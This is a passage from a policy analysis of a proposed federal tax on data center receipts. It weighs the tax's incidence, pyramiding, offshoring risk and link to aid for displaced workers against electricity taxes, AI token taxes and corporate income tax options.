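The Santa Clara result depends on unusually high existing taxes, which account for 80 of the 100 percentage points. It also leaves out the possible income tax deduction, which would save the operator about $1.4 million and lower the total to about 96 percent. Companies have built dozens of data centers in Santa Clara despite its taxes, so either they earn more than Michel assumed or they recover much of the local tax through higher prices. In both cases, the excise tax would leave them with more profit than he calculated.

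Reported profit margins vary widely among cloud companies. Amazon's cloud division had operating income of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a 37 percent margin. A 3 percent tax on all those sales would have been about $3.2 billion, or 8 percent of operating income. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company that rents out AI chips, had a margin of about 17 percent that year, with operating income of $324 million on revenue of $1.9 billion. The same tax would have been about $57 million, or 18 percent of operating income. But after interest and other financial costs, CoreWeave had a net loss of $863 million, which the tax would have increased to about $920 million.

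These 2024 results predate the 2026 building boom, which may have changed both margins. They also cover whole companies, including sites abroad that the August tax would not apply to. They don't suggest that the tax would typically take all of an operator's profit. But CoreWeave's loss shows that a fast-growing company with large debts could owe the tax in a year when it makes no profit.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff wrote that the tax would fall mainly on the largest and most valuable companies. Michel replied that if those companies are also the most profitable, a receipts tax burdens their lower-margin competitors more. Both can be right, because the staff were describing the dollars paid and Michel was describing the share of profit lost. In the 2024 figures, Amazon would have paid more than 50 times as much tax as CoreWeave, but less than half as large a share of its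 operating income.

### Why not rely on the income tax?

Michel argues that the income tax already captures the gains from AI, because successful data centers produce corporate profits and investors pay capital gains tax when they sell their shares. A receipts tax applies even to investments that lose money. Suppose two data centers each take in $1 billion, but one makes $300 million and the other loses $100 million. A 3 percent receipts tax takes $30 million from each. A profit tax could raise the same $60 million by taking 20 percent of the successful site's profit and nothing from the other. Because the government shares the investors' risk under a profit tax, it is less likely than a receipts tax to discourage them from building.

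However, the income tax doesn't collect much yet. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The effective federal rate was 1.4 percent for Amazon and 2.4 percent for Microsoft, according to figures Ramzanali cites from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy.

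Unprofitable AI labs are weak evidence against Michel, since a company that is losing money may have no gain to tax. The low tax rates that profitable companies pay are a better reason to doubt that the income tax is working as Michel describes. Those low rates could justify fixing the income tax instead of adding a tax on receipts, but until Congress fixed it, a receipts tax would raise money that the income tax misses.

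### Who would bear the cost

The calculations above assume that operators pay the tax entirely out of profit. They could instead try to raise prices or pay their suppliers less. To recover a 3 percent tax entirely from customers, an operator would have to raise prices by about 3.09 percent, because the tax also applies to the increase. A customer that used to pay $100 would pay $103.09, and the operator would keep $100 after tax.

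To recover the tax, an operator with a 5 percent margin would need the same price increase as one with a 35 percent margin. This weakens the argument that the tax could put low-margin companies out of business. Michel compares data centers to grocery stores, which typically earn margins of 1 to 3 percent. If every grocery store owed a 3 percent tax on its sales, most would not sell at a loss for long, and food prices would rise. Low-margin data center operators would have more trouble if their competitors didn't raise prices. Hyperscalers with high margins could hold prices down to win customers, and exempt or foreign operators would have no tax to recover.

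How buyers and sellers divide the cost depends on which side can more easily cut back. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which the amount bought or sold changes when the price changes by 1 percent. For a small tax in a competitive market:

**Customers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

If a 1 percent price increase leads operators to offer 3 percent more computing and customers to buy 1 percent less, customers would bear three quarters of the tax. Operators would recover about $2.25 million of a $3 million tax bill through higher prices.

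Operators would probably bear much of the cost in the first year or two. They can't quickly withdraw existing data centers, and many have long leases at fixed prices. Where computing is scarce, they may already charge as much as customers will pay. Over time, they can build less than they otherwise would, which would raise prices and shift more of the cost to customers.

The staff's claim about who would pay is in tension with their argument that strong demand will keep construction going. If customers are willing to pay almost any price for computing, operators can eventually pass the tax on to them. Hyperscalers would still bear the tax on computing they use themselves, unless they recovered it from the people who buy their products or advertising.

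Nearly every American uses services that depend on data centers, so some of the cost of the August proposal could reach most households, but the tax on the computing behind an ordinary subscription would be small. If a $15 video subscription required $1.50 of taxed computing a month, passing on a 3 percent tax would add about 5 cents. A $20 chatbot subscription that used $12 of computing would cost about 37 cents more. *Top Senate Dem's new tax idea gets torched*, a Fox News article (Schmad, 2026), reports that some critics have called the proposal a national internet tax on all Americans, though the August design excludes internet infrastructure.

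A 3 percent tax might raise about $6.4 billion a year from the data centers built in one year at the 2026 pace, by the rough estimate used earlier for worker aid. If the roughly 133 million American households ultimately paid all of it, each would pay an average of about $48 a year. That average would be lower if shareholders, suppliers and foreign customers bore some of the cost, and it would rise as companies built more data centers.

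Suppliers would bear part of the tax if they had to cut prices to keep selling. Nvidia earns enough on its AI chips to offer discounts, but it has little reason to if buyers in other countries will pay the full price. Owners of land with a large grid connection can't move it abroad, so they might have to accept less if the tax reduced what developers could afford.

The tax could also change how companies work. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls a tax on computing power "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance, though Albrecht is discussing such taxes in general, not Wyden's draft. A standard objection is that taxing a business input can push companies toward a more wasteful method. If a company can do a job with $100 of computing or $102 of labor, a 3 percent tax passed on in full raises the computing price to about $103. The company then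 switches to labor, using $2 more in resources to get the same result.

That is a loss only if the untaxed prices were right. If the data center imposed more than $2 of noise, pollution or other harm on its neighbors, using less computing could be an improvement. But receipts are a poor measure of those harms, since a quiet site and a noisy one with the same sales would owe the same tax. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax may make sense for someone who wants less AI. But the staff wrote that they wanted the United States to keep leading in AI, so that defense doesn't fit their explanation of the tax.

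### When companies resell computing

A tax on receipts can apply more than once to the same computing, a problem known as tax pyramiding. Lautz and colleagues note that a gross receipts tax, unlike a sales tax, applies at every stage of production. Wyden's August design would tax only data center operators, so repeated taxation would be less common than under a receipts tax that covers most businesses.

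The clearest risk is in colocation centers, where the landlord and the tenant could both count as operators. If a landlord charged a cloud company $40 million a year, the cloud company sold $100 million of computing, and both owed the tax at 3 percent, the landlord would owe $1.2 million and the cloud company $3 million. The total would be 4.2 percent of what the final customers pay. A hyperscaler that owned the whole site and had the same sales would normally owe only $3 million, so the tax could give large integrated companies an advantage over smaller ones that share a site.

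Ordinary resale wouldn't cause this problem. A broker that rents $50 million of computing and resells it for $60 million doesn't operate a data center, so only the company that does would owe tax, on $50 million. The outcome is less clear if the reseller is a cloud company with its own data centers. The staff described a tax on operators' own data centers, which suggests that the resale would not be taxed. But they also proposed applying the deemed minimum to sites that the largest companies rent, without saying which party would pay. If both companies owed tax on their full receipts, the total would be $3.3 million, or 5.5 percent of the final price.

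Congress could prevent double taxation by letting operators subtract from their taxable amount any payments to other operators that have already paid the tax. In the colocation example, the cloud company would then owe tax on $60 million and the landlord on $40 million, for a total tax of $3 million. States do something similar when they exempt goods bought for resale from sales tax. The staff did not propose such a rule in August.

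### Would companies build fewer data centers?

Michel's model data center would owe $6.6 million a year on a $1 billion investment, which would lower the annual return by 0.66 percentage points before income tax. That would rarely stop a project that investors expected to be very profitable, but it could stop one that was barely worth building.

Debt increases the tax's effect on owners' returns. If the owners put in $300 million and borrowed the other $700 million, a $33 million profit after interest would be an 11 percent return. The excise tax would take $6.6 million of that profit, cutting the return to 8.8 percent. A hyperscaler that pays for construction with its own cash would lose the same amount, but on a $1 billion investment.

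Five years of these payments would cost the operator about $21 million in present value, at an 8 percent discount rate and after the income tax deduction. Losing bonus depreciation on $1 billion of servers would cost $26 million. Wyden's package would impose both costs on a new site, and the excise tax would continue after the fifth year.

As evidence that construction would continue, the staff cited the roughly $700 billion they expected hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of $581 billion in capital spending by a few American hyperscalers. Either figure suggests that many projects could survive a modest tax. But current spending shows what companies build without the tax, and demand could weaken before a new data center opens.

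Michel wrote that the tax could end new data center development. That goes beyond what the model shows, since at a 15 percent margin only one of the 12 places reaches 100 percent, even if prices don't rise. Neither Michel nor the staff estimated how much less companies would build, and Lautz and colleagues modeled only Senator Warner's bill.

### Would construction move abroad?

Lautz and colleagues argue that the proposed taxes could drive data center investment overseas, where the taxes would not apply, and that other AI investment could follow. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warned that blocking data centers would shift their jobs, tax revenue and geopolitical influence to other countries. But a tax of a few percent is much milder than blocking construction, and Lincicome also predicted that companies would build in the United States without all the subsidies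 they now receive.

State tax breaks offer some evidence about what attracts data centers. Virginia became a major hub after it exempted equipment and software from tax nearly two decades ago (Diaz and Levy, *Virginia’s starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*, 2026). The timing suggests that the exemption helped, but not how much, because Virginia had other advantages, such as its fiber network. Oregon attracts data centers with tax incentives, reliable hydropower and a cool, mild climate (OPB, *Oregon Legislature passes ‘POWER Act,’ targeting industrial energy users like data centers*, 2025).

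These state tax breaks can be worth more than the proposed federal tax would cost. Exempting $1 billion of servers from a 6 percent sales tax saves $60 million, about nine years of excise tax on Michel's model data center. States have also copied one another's exemptions. Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*, counts about 38 to 40 states that offer them, so an exemption now does less to set a state apart.

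Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that more than a dozen states are limiting or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centers, and that opponents of the exemptions point to signs that much of the construction would happen without them. Virginia's compromise kept its exemption but added a tax on data centers' electricity, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). The tax is too new to show whether it will change where companies build.

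Taxes already vary a lot within the United States. In the model Michel used, the same data center would pay about $18 million more a year in taxes in Santa Clara than in Charlotte, nearly three times the cost of the proposed excise tax. Companies still build in Santa Clara, so being close to customers or to other networks can outweigh a large tax difference. But moving from California to North Carolina is easier than moving abroad, and a federal tax would apply in both states, so comparing states can't show how many projects would leave the country.

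The hyperscaler's $4 billion site in the earlier example would owe $36.3 million a year under the deemed minimum at a 3 percent rate. If the site drew 100 megawatts around the clock, the tax would be equivalent to paying about 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Industrial power prices in Germany and Britain have recently exceeded typical American prices by more than that, so moving there to avoid the tax would probably not save money. Quebec, Norway and the Gulf states have cheaper power and would be more serious competitors.

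Computing work that doesn't need to be near American users is the most likely to move abroad. A company can train an AI model far from the people who will use it, and a cloud company could serve its French customers from Ireland instead of Virginia. Export controls and data storage rules would limit some of these moves. The staff claimed that the tax would not threaten American leadership in AI, but that depended partly on how the tax would treat foreign data centers, which they had not decided.

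### What the October text might change

Michel, like Lautz and colleagues, was responding to the August white paper. The Senate Finance Committee's October release doesn't address their criticisms. It omits the tax rate, and it mentions neither relief for companies with losses nor a rule for resold computing, though the draft text may include both.

A low rate would address much of the criticism. At 1 percent, Michel's model data center would owe $2.2 million, down from $6.6 million, and its total taxes in Santa Clara would be about 87 percent of profit, down from 100 percent. An unprofitable operator would still owe tax at any rate above zero, so the objection about losses would remain.

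Congress could address that by capping the tax at a fixed share of profit, such as 25 percent. CoreWeave would then have owed nothing in 2024. But companies can lower their reported profit by borrowing more or by paying high fees to related businesses, so the cap would allow some of the avoidance that the staff designed the deemed minimum to prevent.

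## Whether data centers are the right source of money for displaced workers

Wyden's tax would fall on data center operators, but employers decide whether to replace workers with the computing those operators supply, and many of these employers own no data center. The case for the tax therefore depends on how much data centers contribute to job losses and on whether Congress could tax something more directly tied to those losses.

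### Why tax data centers?

The AI that drafts a law firm's contracts or answers a bank's phones usually runs in a data center, so the government could tax its use there without deciding which jobs AI replaced. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains why that decision is hard. The replaced jobs are easy to identify when a call center swaps its staff for chatbots. But a law firm might just hire fewer junior lawyers, and a new company might use AI from the start and never have employees to lay off. A tax on AI layoffs would miss both of these companies, while a data center tax would reach the computing they use.

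Data centers are also easy to find and hard to move once built. An operator can't shift a building and its grid connection to an Irish subsidiary with some paperwork, as an AI company can with a software license. Tax revenue from existing sites is therefore fairly secure, though companies can still choose another country for their next site. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, raised that objection to AI taxes in general, warning that a taxed activity "goes elsewhere". Another Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

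Wyden's tax would fall on many companies that profit from AI but miss others. In a May op-ed, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that trillion-dollar companies control or operate most AI data centers, according to the Miami Herald. But an AI developer that rents all its computing wouldn't owe the tax, nor would a bank that uses the developer's model to cut its payroll.

Taxes already favor machines over people. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali. An employer pays 7.65 percent in payroll tax on a $50,000 salary, or $3,825 a year, but no such tax on software that does the same work. Wamhoff and colleagues add that a company can deduct the full price of a $500,000 machine at once, even if it pays for it over ten years, but can deduct $500,000 of wages only as it pays them. At the 21 percent corporate rate, either deduction saves $105,000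 in total, but the savings on wages, if spread evenly over ten years, are worth only about $76,000 up front at an 8 percent discount rate. A company that pays cash for the machine gets no such advantage, because it deducts the money in the same year it spends it.

Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, a bill separate from S. 5054, would also raise money from data centers to help workers. It would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers. For five years, the Treasury would move the added revenue into a fund for training and other help, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The tax change wouldn't depend on why workers lost their jobs, and workers wouldn't have to prove that AI was the cause to get help.

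### Email, video and employers without data centers

Wyden's August definition of a data center covers every kind of computing, so much of the tax would fall on services that don't displace workers. If AI brings in 20 percent of a site's $100 million in receipts, a 3 percent tax would collect $600,000 from AI services and $2.4 million from email, video and ordinary business software.

Warner's fund bill uses the same 20 percent AI threshold as S. 5054. This spares a site that only handles email, but an operator that goes from 19 to 20 percent loses the tax break on all its equipment.

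A data center tax would also leave employers with nearly all of their savings from automation. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) lists law firms, banks and technology companies among the employers that have already made AI-related layoffs. Suppose a law firm cuts 50 paralegals who together earn $5 million a year and instead pays an AI developer $500,000 a year. If the developer spends half of that on rented computing, a 3 percent tax on the data center comes to $7,500. Even if the law firm bears the whole tax through higher prices, it still saves about $4.49 million a year.

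State unemployment taxes are more closely tied to job losses than a data center tax is, because an employer whose former workers claim benefits generally pays a higher rate. Congress could go further with a layoff tax or a surcharge on employers that displace workers, both among Ramzanali's 34 options. But such taxes can make employers more reluctant to hire, and they would not tax a law firm for never hiring junior lawyers.

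Congress doesn't have to fund a program by taxing whoever caused the need for it. It pays for food assistance from general revenue and could pay for retraining the same way. But the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff argued that those who cause the need should pay, and their argument is stronger for noise and electricity prices than for a paralegal's job loss.

### The Tax Policy Center's critique

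Writing for the Tax Policy Center, a research group run by the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, Gordon and Patel complained that lawmakers were choosing a tax before settling its purpose. They also argued that a tax on AI can slow its adoption or raise money but can't do much of both, because if the tax sharply reduces AI use, little remains to tax.

The Democratic staff appear to have chosen revenue as the goal, since they expected construction to continue. The Senate Finance Committee's October heading also gives worker assistance as a purpose, which partly answers Gordon and Patel. But the August paper gave several other reasons for the tax, including water shortages, noise and higher energy prices, and receipts are a poor measure of all of them.

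Gordon and Patel would rather strengthen taxes on income from capital, such as corporate profits and gains on shares. They cite a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner on how AI could affect federal debt. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the debt will rise from 101 percent of gross domestic product to 175 percent by 2056. In the paper's scenarios, AI lowers that figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, so debt still reaches at least 126 percent. The projected debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to owners. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would drop below its current share of the economy.

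The data center tax's small size relative to the national debt is a weak objection, because Wyden hasn't offered the tax as a solution to the debt. The finding about capital income is a stronger objection. A broad tax on capital would raise more money as income moved from workers to owners, which is when displaced workers would need the most help. The IRS could also collect it without defining AI or data centers.

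### The main alternatives

The table compares Wyden's August design with taxes that other lawmakers have proposed or enacted.

| Tax | What it measures | What it discourages | Who escapes it | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's receipts tax | Data center sales, or a minimum based on costs | Building and running data centers in the United States | Excluded small sites, employers that buy AI, possibly foreign sites | Worker aid, according to the October heading, with no announced guarantee |
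| Salinas's electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Electricity use, especially by inefficient equipment | Sites of 1 megawatt or less | Equally to funds for public lands, housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy loan guarantees |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Electricity use in Virginia | Sites in other states, internet access facilities | The state's general fund, up to $600 million a year |
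| Warren's energy tax | Energy use | Energy use by AI data centers | Employers that buy AI | Health care, education, jobs and unemployment insurance |
| Casar's AI tax | Value of tokens, or AI revenue | Selling and using AI | Data center work unrelated to AI | A public jobs program |
| Corporate income tax | Profit | Some investment, depending on the deductions | Companies without taxable profit, most partnerships | The federal general fund |

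### Taxing electricity

Representative Andrea Salinas's bill, H.R. 10102, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity used by data centers with a capacity or peak demand above 1 megawatt. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centers used in 2023. Public Citizen cites estimates that their demand could double or triple by 2028, in which case the tax would raise roughly $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

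Electricity use is a good measure of the strain that data centers put on the grid, but it doesn't track job losses well. If a new chip does the same work with half the power, the tax on that work falls by half, even though the AI replaces just as many people.

Electricity is easy to measure when a utility supplies it, but Wamhoff and colleagues warn that utilities don't monitor power that data centers generate on site. Rep. Andrea Salinas's text taxes all electricity a data center uses but has no reporting rule for on-site power. It also imposes the tax on "each data center" without specifying which company pays when several share a building.

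Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators that generate their own power must report it and pay the tax of $0.011 per kilowatt-hour directly to the state. For other electricity, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. Wyden could use the utility-account rule for an energy tax, but it wouldn't settle who owes tax on a shared site's receipts.

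After covering administrative costs, Virginia must refund anything it collects above $600 million a year to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach that limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, and beyond that point new data centers add nothing to the state budget. The full $600 million is about 30 percent of what Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost in fiscal 2025, which Bloomberg Law put at nearly $2 billion.

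Warren's proposal is closer to Wyden's in purpose. Her office's *Warren for TIME* (2026) describes a tax on the energy used by AI data centers. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'* reported her argument that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Common Dreams quoted her list of uses for new tax revenue, including universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance. A tax on the scale of Salinas's could pay for only a small part of that list.

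### A 100-megawatt site

A 100-megawatt data center running at an average of 80 percent of capacity uses about 701 million kilowatt-hours a year (100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8). It would owe about $7 million under Salinas's bill. A 3 percent receipts tax would raise the same amount from a site with about $234 million in receipts.

A site's actual receipts depend heavily on what it sells. CoreWeave had $1.9 billion of revenue in 2024 and about 360 megawatts of active power at year-end, or roughly $5.3 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would take in about $530 million. This is probably a low estimate for a company like CoreWeave, which was adding capacity throughout the year. A landlord that provides only space, power and cooling earns much less. The table assumes that a landlord charges $150 per kilowatt a month, excluding electricity, and also includes the hyperscaler's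 site from the earlier examples.

| Tax | Taxable amount | Annual tax |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas, 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 701 million kilowatt-hours | $7.0 million |
| Virginia, 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | 701 million kilowatt-hours | $7.7 million, before any refund |
| 3 percent of a landlord's receipts | $180 million | $5.4 million |
| 3 percent of receipts at CoreWeave's 2024 rate | $530 million | $15.9 million |
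| 3 percent of the hyperscaler's deemed minimum | $1.21 billion | $36.3 million |

The receipts tax takes more from companies that sell more valuable services, which fits the goal of charging those that gain from AI. But the amount owed could change by tens of millions of dollars depending on which company counts as the operator and whether the deemed minimum applies. The electricity tax stays the same however the companies write their contracts. At a 1 percent rate, the receipts tax on the CoreWeave-style site would be $5.3 million, less than Salinas would charge.

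Public Citizen suggested that Congress use both taxes. At a 3 percent receipts rate and Salinas's electricity rate, the CoreWeave-style site would owe about $23 million. Public Citizen treats data centers of at least 20 megawatts as large enough to matter and proposed that the IRS get energy data from the Energy Information Administration. Congress could use the electricity revenue to lower household energy bills and the receipts revenue to help workers. That would give each tax a clearer purpose, but two taxes owed regardless of profit would burden low-margin operators even more.

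### Taxing AI use

Representative Greg Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would tax AI itself. It covers companies that develop or sell access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). When unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would owe 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is greater, Osmonbekov reported. The rates rise with unemployment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use.

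Developers already count tokens for billing, but each decides what counts as a token. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different counts in different models, and that a company could change how it counts them. Casar's revenue test limits the benefit of doing so. At these rates, the token test matters only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. This could happen if a company included AI in its office software at no extra charge. With no AI revenue and $400 million worth of tokens, it would owe $8 million.

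Casar's tax is more closely tied to the employer's decision than Wyden's, but it would still take little of the savings. In the law firm example, the developer would owe $15,000 on its $500,000 of revenue, twice the data center tax. The tax would also apply to AI that helps people do their jobs without replacing anyone.

An employer can avoid paying an AI developer by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A bank that ran one on its own servers might owe nothing under Wyden's August design, because the servers would generate no sales. Casar would tax the bank if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, but the IRS would again have to determine why a job disappeared.

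Linking the tax rate to unemployment would bring in more money when more people needed work. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. If a banking crisis pushed it to 8 percent, AI companies would pay a higher rate for job losses they hadn't caused.

Casar would spend the money to create jobs. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, he compared relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". Wyden's Transition Wages would instead support displaced workers while they train for other work, which helps only if employers have jobs to fill.

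### Taxing profits or consumption

Public finance economists generally prefer taxes on profits or consumption to taxes on what businesses use in production. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should leave business inputs untaxed even when it needs revenue, because taxing them makes production less efficient. Computing is often such an input, as are the tokens businesses buy. The result assumes competitive markets and a government that can tax pure profits effectively, and the AI industry may not meet either condition.

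Casar replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI would grow as AI caused more unemployment. But a profit tax can reach employers that a data center tax barely affects. If a bank made the same change as the law firm and its taxable profit rose by $4.5 million, it would owe another $945,000 in corporate income tax at 21 percent, compared with the $7,500 from a data center tax. The government could still lose more than it gained, because payroll taxes on the paralegals' $5 million in wages would have raised about $765,000, and the paralegals would have paid income tax too.

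Taxes on profits and capital have gaps too. Most law firms are partnerships, so their partners pay personal income tax instead of the corporate tax. AI developers that lose money owe no corporate income tax, and profitable companies can shift some profits abroad. Wamhoff and colleagues also point out that shareholders owe nothing on rising share prices until they sell, and that no one owes income tax on those gains if the shareholders die before selling. Closing these gaps would raise money from many industries, whether or not they used AI.

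A broad consumption tax would tax the gains from AI when their owners spent them. Gordon and Patel say many public finance economists have long favored such a tax. But a displaced paralegal would pay it on everyday purchases, while a wealthy investor could postpone most of it by saving. Congress would need to provide rebates or larger benefits to keep the tax from taking back part of the aid.

Raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in more than $10 billion a year, based on Congressional Budget Office estimates. An increase of less than one point would match the roughly $6.4 billion a year that a 3 percent receipts tax might raise from data centers built at the 2026 pace. The higher rate would reach profitable employers as well as the companies that supply their computing. The Democratic staff favored both raising the corporate rate and taxing data centers. With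 both taxes, Congress could fund most of the worker aid from the corporate tax and use the data center tax mainly for the costs that data centers impose on their neighbors.
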